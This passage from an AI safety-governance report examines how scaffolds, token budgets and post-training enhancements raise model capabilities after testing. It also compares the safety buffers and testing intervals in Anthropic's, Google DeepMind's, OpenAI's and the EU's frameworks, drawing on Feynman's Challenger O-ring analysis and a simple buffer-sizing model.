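The study is good evidence about August 2025 but weaker evidence about later dates. Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed some capability because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They cite earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance. Anyone who has the weights can combine them with newer scaffolds, so an inability argument for an open-weight model has to hold for as long as people use the model.

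Wallace and colleagues also argued that the release added little risk because other open models already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. They warned that a series of releases could still bring open models up to the High level, even if each one added little.

They also ran their tests on a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in capability to the final model. They caution that its scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the released version.

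### Scaffolds and tools

METR (2024) separated the effect of a developer's own training from the effect of scaffolds, using 195 fairly easy tasks in areas such as programming, answering questions and fixing servers. It held the scaffold fixed and compared three versions of GPT-4, from the raw model to OpenAI's June 2023 update. It then held the model fixed and improved the scaffold.

With the same simple scaffold, the raw GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version completed about 30%. That gain was about as large as the one METR saw when it switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with its best scaffold. METR's own improvements raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They included better tools and prompts, and a second model, trained on human ratings, that chose among eight actions GPT-4 proposed at each step.

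METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to work through tasks. This would reassure the company in the example, because it implies that the largest gains come before release, when the company can still test for them. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It had limited access to the model, tried a somewhat idiosyncratic set of techniques, and used tasks that were not focused on dangerous abilities. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one, so a tester who used a standard scaffold could have underestimated the same model.

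How a scaffold handles memory has much larger effects on later models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions, and it does not test for danger. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's flagship model with two scaffolds, or harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations into summaries.

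Those are the best scores with each harness, and they come from different reasoning-effort settings. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the highest setting, and 35.2% and 96.7% with reasoning turned off. On these games, changing the harness made a larger difference than changing the reasoning effort.

Whether the gap counts as under-elicitation depends on what was available at the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, so a safety tester who relied on the generic harness would have underrated the system people were using. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a poor score,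 but ARC Prize's results for Astra show that the effect is real.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies. A company that uses a trend in a safety case should keep one scaffold unchanged so that its scores are comparable over time, but it should start the forecast from the best score it can get with every tool available. These two kinds of score are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news outlet, admits that it made the same comparison.

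### More computation per task

A model can also do better with the same weights and tools if its user lets it work for longer. Evaluators usually measure how long it works in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and limit how many it may use on each task. Extra tokens can go into one long attempt, which gives the model time to notice and correct mistakes, or into many separate attempts, any one of which might succeed.

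In METR's 2024 study, GPT-4 had stopped improving by the time it had used 500,000 tokens, but the models that AISI tested later kept improving far beyond that point. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in tokens brought a roughly equal gain in their progress through the simulated attacks, with no plateau. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. A company that still used METR's 500,000 tokens as its limit in 2026 would have stopped its tests far too early.

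Larger token budgets also require different methods. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times more than typical benchmarks allow. The experimenters had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text grew too long. They let it submit up to 999 answers per task, but stopped it if three or more consecutive answers were nearly identical.

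AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how time horizons change with the token limit. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. On AISI's hacking exercises, the frontier time horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

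AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A fixed token limit therefore hides more of each new model's ability, which makes the doubling time look too long and the scores too low. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. If the company measured its three-month doubling time with a tight limit and its exercises behaved like AISI's, the doubling time with a generous limit would be about 1.9 months, below the 2.2 months that the August forecast needs.

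More tokens do not help on every task. On a test of answers to medical questions, every model AISI examined reached its best score within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computation is most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. Wallace and colleagues' results with gpt-oss fit this. The model's scores on multiple-choice biology questions did not improve when they asked each question many times and took the most common answer. They estimated that reaching a high success rate on the hardest hacking exercises would take several hundred attempts at each.

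The company could measure most of this before release by raising the limit until scores stop improving. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on predicting performance at a large budget from cheaper runs. Goemans, Altman and colleagues also think inference gain is the most promising of their three categories for forecasting, because researchers have started to find regular relationships between computation and performance. The company would still have to forecast the price of tokens, because a run that is too expensive for a data analyst in March may be affordable in August.

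### Restricted data and equipment

Sometimes testers cannot find a capability because they lack something that the user has. Goemans, Altman and colleagues give examples such as government expertise in nuclear physics, classified data on software vulnerabilities and specialised hardware. A government could combine a model with such assets and obtain capabilities that its developer cannot lawfully test.

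Few organisations hold assets of this kind, so asset gain would not help the ordinary customer in the cyber template's worked example. It is therefore easy to set aside in a safety case about amateurs, but much harder to set aside in one about well-resourced states. Goemans, Altman and colleagues say that its size is very hard to estimate and that it looks harder to forecast than the other two gains, because nobody has a baseline to extrapolate from. They suggest that developers work with national security authorities on tests that include restricted material, but expect the results to be hard to generalise.

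They also mention three changes that may become important later. Developers may put models into robots, which gives them physical abilities and physical ways to fail. They may build models that continue to learn during use, so the weights that testers examined would soon be replaced. And large numbers of interacting AI systems may together do things that no test of a single model would show. Continual learning is the most difficult of these to address in an inability argument, because every day of use would train the model a little further.

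### Compute-equivalent gain

A company that expects several of these changes at once needs a way to compare them. If a browser raises a model's score on factual questions by ten percentage points and a new prompt raises its mathematics score by five, the company can't tell from those figures which gain is larger. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring each enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

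The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is difficult because nobody may have trained a model of exactly the right size. Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments, and often settled for a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. The gain from the tools on those tests was therefore more than 20-fold, but how much more is unknown. On another test, question answering, they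 could show only that Toolformer beat a model with about 7 times as much training computation.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
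| An agent that divides up work and keeps a memory | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT: training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They concluded that many more people could improve a frontier model than could afford to train one, so they suggested a safety buffer.

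They did not have high confidence in any single figure, and thought the estimates were informative mainly as a group. A gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as 20 times more training would, because most enhancements help only with particular kinds of task. They also did not know how the gains change as models grow, or how large the combined gain from several enhancements would be. Multiplying the numbers in the table would therefore give a very unreliable estimate of the combined gain.

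By 2026 these figures were mostly of historical interest, because developers now routinely build step-by-step reasoning, tools and instruction training into their products. A competent test in March already includes these enhancements, so counting them again as future gains would exaggerate how much the model could still improve by August. METR's study of GPT-4 suggests that the error could be large, since most of the improvement METR measured had already come from OpenAI's own training. A company needs figures for enhancements that its testers have not used, and those figures are harder to obtain.

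Newer estimates in the same unit are scarce. In a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, Eli and Joel wanted to forecast these gains, but they presented the work as background for planned experiments and acknowledged a lot of guesswork. Goemans, Altman and colleagues call for better measures but still cite the 2023 survey to suggest that asset gain could be large, since specialised data sets have brought improvements equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training computation. The survey's gains of that size came from cleaned-up scientific and mathematical text combined with repeated attempts at each question, and from InstructGPT's training on human instructions and preferences. Neither involved restricted data, so they are weak evidence of what classified material would add.

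Recent measurements tend to use time instead. Epoch AI reported its result for Mythos Preview as months ahead of a trend, and AISI's figures allow a similar calculation. The larger token budget raised AISI's figure from 2 hours to 14, which is about 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that each doubling took 4.7 months, and at that rate the increase equals about 13 months of progress. The newest models have improved faster than that, so the same increase would equal fewer months.

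Measuring a gain in time is convenient for an argument based on a trend, because the company can compare the gain directly with the months until its next test. But the unit can shift, because the trend that defines it also depends on how many tokens the testers allowed.

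## Safety buffers and the rules developers have published

After a company estimates how far its model may improve before the next test, it still has to decide how large a safety buffer to leave. Developers use the term "safety buffer" for three things that work differently.

A safety buffer is most often a gap between two levels of capability. In the running example, the company thinks hacking ability becomes dangerous when a model can finish 40-hour exercises, so it might decide to act as soon as a model can finish 10-hour ones. The gap is then a factor of 4, or two doublings.

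A buffer can also be an allowance for expected gains. The company adds the expected improvement to the measured score and argues that a model at that level would still be safe. If it expects new tools to double the March score of 8 hours over the next year, it has to show that a 16-hour model would be harmless.

In other documents, the buffer is an expiry date, after which the company may no longer rely on the result. At one doubling every three months, a score of 8 hours reaches 40 hours in just under seven months. The March result should therefore expire before October, and sooner if the company is unsure of the doubling time.

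An expiry date is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see when it has passed. A gap is harder to check, because its width depends on where the danger begins, which nobody has observed. An allowance is a forecast, so it is too small whenever progress is faster than predicted. A company can use all three together, but it must not count the same part of the gap as cover for both testing error and later growth. For example, if the March testers brought out only half of the model's ability, that error uses up one of the two doublings in the gap and leaves room for three months of growth instead of the six the company expected.

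### The allowance in GovAI's sketch

*Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a safety case for a hypothetical model trained with 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and available to anyone with a free online account. Its assumptions include a two-part buffer. One part covers a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and the other covers additional training "using over 10% of pre-training compute". The developer has to prepare a new safety case once these buffers are used up.

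Read literally, "over 10%" sets no upper limit on the extra training. Buhl and colleagues presumably mean that the developer must start again once further training passes 10% of the original amount, which for this model is 10^25 operations.

The buffer allows for a year of expected gains, and the safety case expires once gains reach that amount. If outsiders build a year's worth of better scaffolds in four months, the safety case expires after four months. The developer therefore has to keep measuring what people achieve with the model.

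The evidence in the sketch includes a trend extrapolation that forecasts the effect of enhancements after release. This forecast has to meet a demanding standard, because under the sketch even a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. That limit is far stricter than the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example.

Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. The description of the buffer lists scaffolds, prompts and further training but leaves out extra computation per task. This omission is important because extra computation made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests.

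### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) set a numerical safety buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic classified its own models as ASL-2. It promised to pause training before a model reached ASL-3 if it had not yet put the stronger security for that level in place, so it needed tests that would warn it before a model got there.

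The policy measured distance in effective compute, which Anthropic defined as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a capability level 6x below the one it was worried about.

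Suppose a model scores just under the trigger. Anthropic continues training and tests again when effective compute has grown fourfold, and this time the model crosses the trigger. It is now almost 4x past the trigger, and the dangerous level is 6x past it, so a factor of about 1.5 remains. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue during testing, and a 6x interval between tests would have left none.

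A rule based on fourfold increases in effective compute misses some improvements. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's error on a set of test data, and giving the model a browser does not change that error. Its policy therefore also required tests every three months to detect improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

A model also counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous abilities or could gain them through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. Many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed cost less than that. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could not keep it below ASL-3, because anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove the refusals within the 1%. The rule covered the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, but not techniques invented later.

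Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the buffer would fail. If it discovered that testers had underestimated a released model and that the model could pass the warning tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for danger. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

A year later the company reviewed how well it had followed these rules. The findings are in the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some had omitted basic methods such as asking the model to reason step by step. In one area, which the log does not name, the tests "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer".

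Anthropic said its techniques could not give confident predictions about buffers, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), removed both the 6x buffer and the 1% figure because, according to the changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer required with confidence. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

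The testing interval also changed. Full testing became due when a model had gained 4x in effective compute on relevant automated tests since the last fully tested model, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. It said the previous three-month limit had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

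The compute rule would often have come due first. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute at the frontier grew 35x a year between 2018 and 2024, counting more computation, better algorithms and post-training enhancements. At that rate, effective compute quadruples in a little under five months.

With the 6x figure gone, the buffer consisted of a judgement and a forecast. Testers had to estimate informally how much widely available techniques might improve the model, and predict how it would do on the same tests at the next round. Anthropic hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judgements about risk, which implies that in 2024 they were not. The developer also had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". In Toulmin's terms, this openly stated exception is the rebuttal.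 It meant that the developer did not have to show that such advances were unlikely, although they were the event most likely to make the forecast wrong.

One new safeguard usefully replaced part of the old buffer. If a model came out just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Unlike a fixed 4x rule, this safeguard could shorten the interval when the gap to the threshold was small, but the officer did not have to use it.

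Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept the rule of 4x or six months.

### Risk Reports and a threshold made from a trend

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has neither a testing interval measured in effective compute nor a numerical buffer. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

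Anthropic wants a Risk Report to stay applicable for several months, so the report still needs some allowance for later capability gains. The policy does not specify how to calculate this allowance, so readers must look for its size in each report.

The consequences of crossing a threshold, which determine what a buffer is for, changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The buffer gave it time to finish those safeguards. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. Anthropic still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead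 of every competitor in developing a very capable model.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI systems that speed up AI research, is now defined partly by a trend. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the previous rate and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress it had seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is 9x effective growth a year, so double the rate is 81x a year, or two years of growth in one.

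This threshold differs from the 40 hours in the running example because a company can cross it just by seeing its trend steepen, or expecting it to, without any single model becoming more dangerous. The July 2026 revision also clarified that constant progress does not count, even if the company believes progress would have slowed without AI.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic told American securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had judged that model to be below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single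 model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

METR had reached a similar view, estimating that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval includes the policy's factor of 2, but METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier scores on one index, which is a looser test than the policy describes.

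METR also reviewed the automated research section of the August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the warning came late, though no disaster followed. METR had access to private data, so a reader of the public report could not have made the same check.

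Anthropic disclosed that it had not always spotted significant accelerations immediately and might fail to do so in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch article. The company was also considering another update to the policy. At the end of the month, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic pause even when none of its commitments requires it.

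### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It said it would design its early-warning tests to leave an adequate safety buffer below each critical capability level, but did not say how large the buffer would be. With tests 6x apart in effective compute, the buffer had to be larger than Anthropic's, or a model could have crossed the whole buffer between two tests.

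The second version, in February 2025, dropped both figures. The company committed to regularly testing its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It introduced the alert thresholds later used in the Gemini 3.1 Pro assessment. It also reserved the right to test more often, or to move an alert threshold, if the rate of progress made the buffer seem inadequate.

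This last rule is sensible because it ties the buffer to the speed of the trend. If models start improving twice as fast, a buffer that used to last a year lasts six months, and the company should widen it or test sooner. But outsiders cannot check whether Google DeepMind is following the rule, because the framework gives neither the size of the buffer nor the rate of progress that would make it inadequate.

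OpenAI started with the shortest testing interval. Its Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, called for testing whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no numerical gap between the tests and the thresholds, but some safeguards applied as soon as OpenAI reached a given risk level or forecast that it would. This serves the same purpose as a safety buffer, because the company has to act on the risk level it expects to reach, but it gives no protection if the forecast is too low.

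The April 2025 version tied testing to specific events. OpenAI committed to assessing each new frontier model it planned to release and any update that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It would also reassess an existing model if a significant change in how it was deployed meant the earlier report no longer reasonably applied.

In the running example, an interval in effective compute would never have required a test of the August browser. An event rule is an improvement because it would require one if the company judged the browser significant. But the company makes that judgement itself, and a scaffold built by a customer would not trigger the rule because it is not an event at the company.

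### The EU Code's safety margin

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories sort risks into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They must include a safety margin in that decision.

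In setting the margin, signatories must account for possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment. They must do the same for the assessment itself, where examples include under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The margin must also allow for safeguards working less well than expected, for instance because users find ways around them.

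The mention of historical accuracy is valuable because it is close to one of the critical questions in the scheme for trends, which is how earlier forecasts turned out. A developer that underestimated its models in its last three assessments would struggle to defend an unchanged margin.

The Code sets no figure for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk. The same margin has to cover all three kinds of uncertainty. If the company in the example had a gap of two doublings and used one to account for under-elicitation, it would have to show that the other was enough to cover both later gains and weak safeguards.

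Signatories also choose when to run lighter tests, which they may schedule by time, training computation, stage of development or the tools a model can use. For their most capable models on the market, they generally have to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. They must also estimate when they will build a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached, so each signatory has to forecast capabilities even if its safety case doesn't use a forecast.

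| Date | Rule | When the developer tests or reports again | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | 6x in effective compute |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Above 2x in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure; some safeguards start on a forecast |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Aim of every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", no figure |
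| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | 4x in effective compute or 6 months of accumulated enhancements | No figure; informal forecasts |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Regularly, and for exceptional increases | No figure; alert threshold can move |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | New frontier models and significant changes | No figure |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | At points the developer sets; report updates generally every 6 months for the most capable models | No figure; must allow for later gains |
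| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No figure |

Each of the three companies began with a number for at least one part of its rule and later removed it or, in Anthropic's case, replaced it with reporting dates. A developer can still keep its margin without the number by testing more often than its policy requires, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it has.

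### The O-ring's safety factor of three

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, added an appendix to its report about how NASA had judged the shuttle's reliability.

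On some earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the O-rings, on one flight to a third of the ring's radius. In engineers' experiments, a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a "safety factor of three".

Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term "safety factor." Engineers might design a bridge to carry three times its expected load to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so erosion was evidence that something was wrong. Until NASA understood why it happened, nobody could be confident that the next flight would not produce three times as much erosion.

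In the comparison with AI models, the counterpart of erosion is a result that the forecast did not allow for. Developers intend their models to improve, so a model that reaches an alert threshold on schedule is more like a bridge carrying its ordinary load. In the running example, the company expects its June model to reach 16 hours. If it reaches 30 hours instead, the company could point out that the model is still 10 hours below the danger level. Feynman would have objected that the method for setting the buffer had just failed, and that the remaining 10 hours give no assurance about September.

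By this standard, Anthropic's 6x buffer began as a real margin. The company chose it in advance, made it larger than the 4x gain it expected between tests, and committed to act when a model triggered a test. But in the area where nobody had designed the tests to establish a 6x distance, the danger might have been 2x or 20x away. NASA had one advantage, because its engineers had cut an O-ring until it failed. AI developers cannot train a model until it causes a catastrophe, so their failure point is always an estimate, usually made by experts in weapons or computer security.

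The 2023 policy also allowed Anthropic to write new tests if a model triggered one and the company decided that the test had been too cautious. This is reasonable, since early-warning tests may well be badly calibrated, but it can also lead people to treat warnings as normal. Feynman observed that NASA's standards for approving flights tended to grow less strict, partly because people took a successful flight as proof that its risks were acceptable. Anthropic guarded against this to some extent by requiring a thorough analysis and a published change to the policy before training could resume.

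Feynman's argument also supports dropping the number. A factor of 6 that nobody could measure would have sounded rigorous but meant little more than the O-ring's factor of three. However, nobody can see a buffer fail if it has no number. If Google DeepMind concluded that its buffer was half the size it had thought, it would not have to change any published figure. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing the scores it expects at the next round of tests. A wrong forecast would then count as a failure of the method, even if the model was harmless.

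Feynman also examined the formula that NASA used to predict erosion. Engineers had fitted a curve to data without a physical understanding of the process, and the data points ranged from about half to twice the values on the curve. He concluded that this scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted a reasonable possibility. A company that fits a doubling time to its test scores can make the same check. If past models have scored as much as twice the value on its curve, the next one may too, so the company needs a full doubling of room for scatter, plus more for new tools, cheaper computation or a change in the trend.

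## How large a buffer the evidence supports

A developer can add its allowances for scatter, new tools and faster progress if it states them all in the same unit. Effective compute is a natural choice because Anthropic used it in 2023 for both its 6x buffer and its 4x testing interval, and outside researchers try to measure how fast it grows.

### A sizing model

The model below is a new and deliberately simple illustration, which comes from neither the developers' policies nor the research literature. It requires a buffer to cover four things:

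- growth in effective compute between one test and the next
- further growth while the developer responds to a worrying result
- gains from post-training enhancements that the testers did not use
- the amount by which the testers underrated the model

Each of these is a factor, and the factors multiply. Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year, the developer tests every t years and it needs r years to respond. Suppose also that the missing enhancements are worth P times as much training compute, and that the testers underrated the model by a factor of E. The buffer B is large enough if

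B ≥ g^(t + r) × P × E

The factors add on a logarithmic scale, so a developer can express each one as a number of doublings and see which is largest.

If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. Based on growth alone, a buffer of B times then lasts 12 × log B / log 15 months, which is about 6.1 months for a 4x buffer and 7.9 months for a 6x one. If efficiency grows 6x a year instead, these buffers last about 4.9 and 6.3 months.

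In the worst case, Anthropic's 2023 policy left a 1.5x margin. By the same calculation, that margin lasts 55 days at 15x a year and 44 days at 30x. Within that time, Anthropic had to finish its tests and either stop training or have the safeguards ready.

New tools could use up the margin much faster. A single enhancement worth a 5x increase in training compute would immediately use up a 4x buffer. It would leave only a factor of 1.2 from a 6x buffer, which would last about 25 days at the slower growth rate. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than 5x.

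The table adds up the four allowances for a developer that tests at every 4x, takes two months to respond, expects one 5x enhancement, and thinks its testers may have missed as much capability as doubling compute would add.

| What the buffer has to cover | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 4 | 2.00 |
| Growth during a two-month response, at 15x a year | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| Post-training gains | 5 | 2.32 |
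| Measurement error | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | about 63 | 5.97 |

The total is about ten times Anthropic's old buffer. It depends heavily on the 5x enhancement, which is probably too high for a 2026 model that already comes with tools and step-by-step reasoning. If the remaining gains are worth only 2x, the developer needs a buffer of about 25x, which is still four times the old one.

In the running example, hacking ability doubles every three months, or 16x a year. That is close enough to the 15x yearly growth in effective compute to treat a doubling in hours as a doubling in effective compute. The March score of 8 hours was about 5x below the 40-hour danger level. Growth until August uses up a factor of about 3, and a two-month response uses up nearly all the rest. This leaves almost no margin in case the browser helps more than past tools did or the testers made a mistake.

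### How fast effective compute grows

The model uses two growth rates, and researchers know the one for training compute much better than the one for efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. With efficiency growing 3x a year, moving from the low end of that interval to the high end shortens the life of a 4x buffer only from 6.7 months to 5.8.

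Compute growth could also slow. The length of frontier training runs has been growing about 1.4x a year, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep them under about nine months, a limit it expects developers to reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year and the 4x buffer would last 7 months. Developers could respond by using more chips, so a cautious company should not count on the extra month.

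An industry average may also be wrong for a particular company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.39 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The paper treats this fourfold rise as a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers, and it cautions that spending is not the same as physical compute. A developer knows its own schedule and should use that instead of the industry average. If its next training run is ten times larger than its last, a 6x buffer will run out partway through.

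Algorithmic efficiency, or how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability, is much harder to estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3x a year from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, after removing the effects of hardware prices and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this alongside two similar figures, an Epoch AI estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

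The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its author's personal views, collects published estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Most of them come from small sets of models whose training compute outsiders had to guess. The author worked on some of these estimates, including one that assumed every company had equally good algorithms at any given time. He or she accepts a critic's point that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

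The same author nevertheless now thinks the 3x figure is too low, partly because older estimates mostly left out post-training improvements. His best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed. The two figures may be compatible, since the newsletter post attributes much of the recent gain to better data.

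| Growth in efficiency | Source of the figure | Growth in effective compute | 4x buffer lasts | 6x buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x a year | Gundlach, data and size fixed | 8x a year | 8.0 months | 10.3 months |
| 3x a year | *The Price of Progress* | 15x a year | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 6x a year | A 2025 estimate listed in the Epoch AI newsletter | 30x a year | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
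| 10x a year | Best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter | 50x a year | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |
| 50x a year | Top of the newsletter's 80% range | 250x a year | 3.0 months | 3.9 months |

A developer without better information should probably plan for the bottom row, which means testing about every three months if it has a 4x buffer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started with checks every three months and later dropped them.

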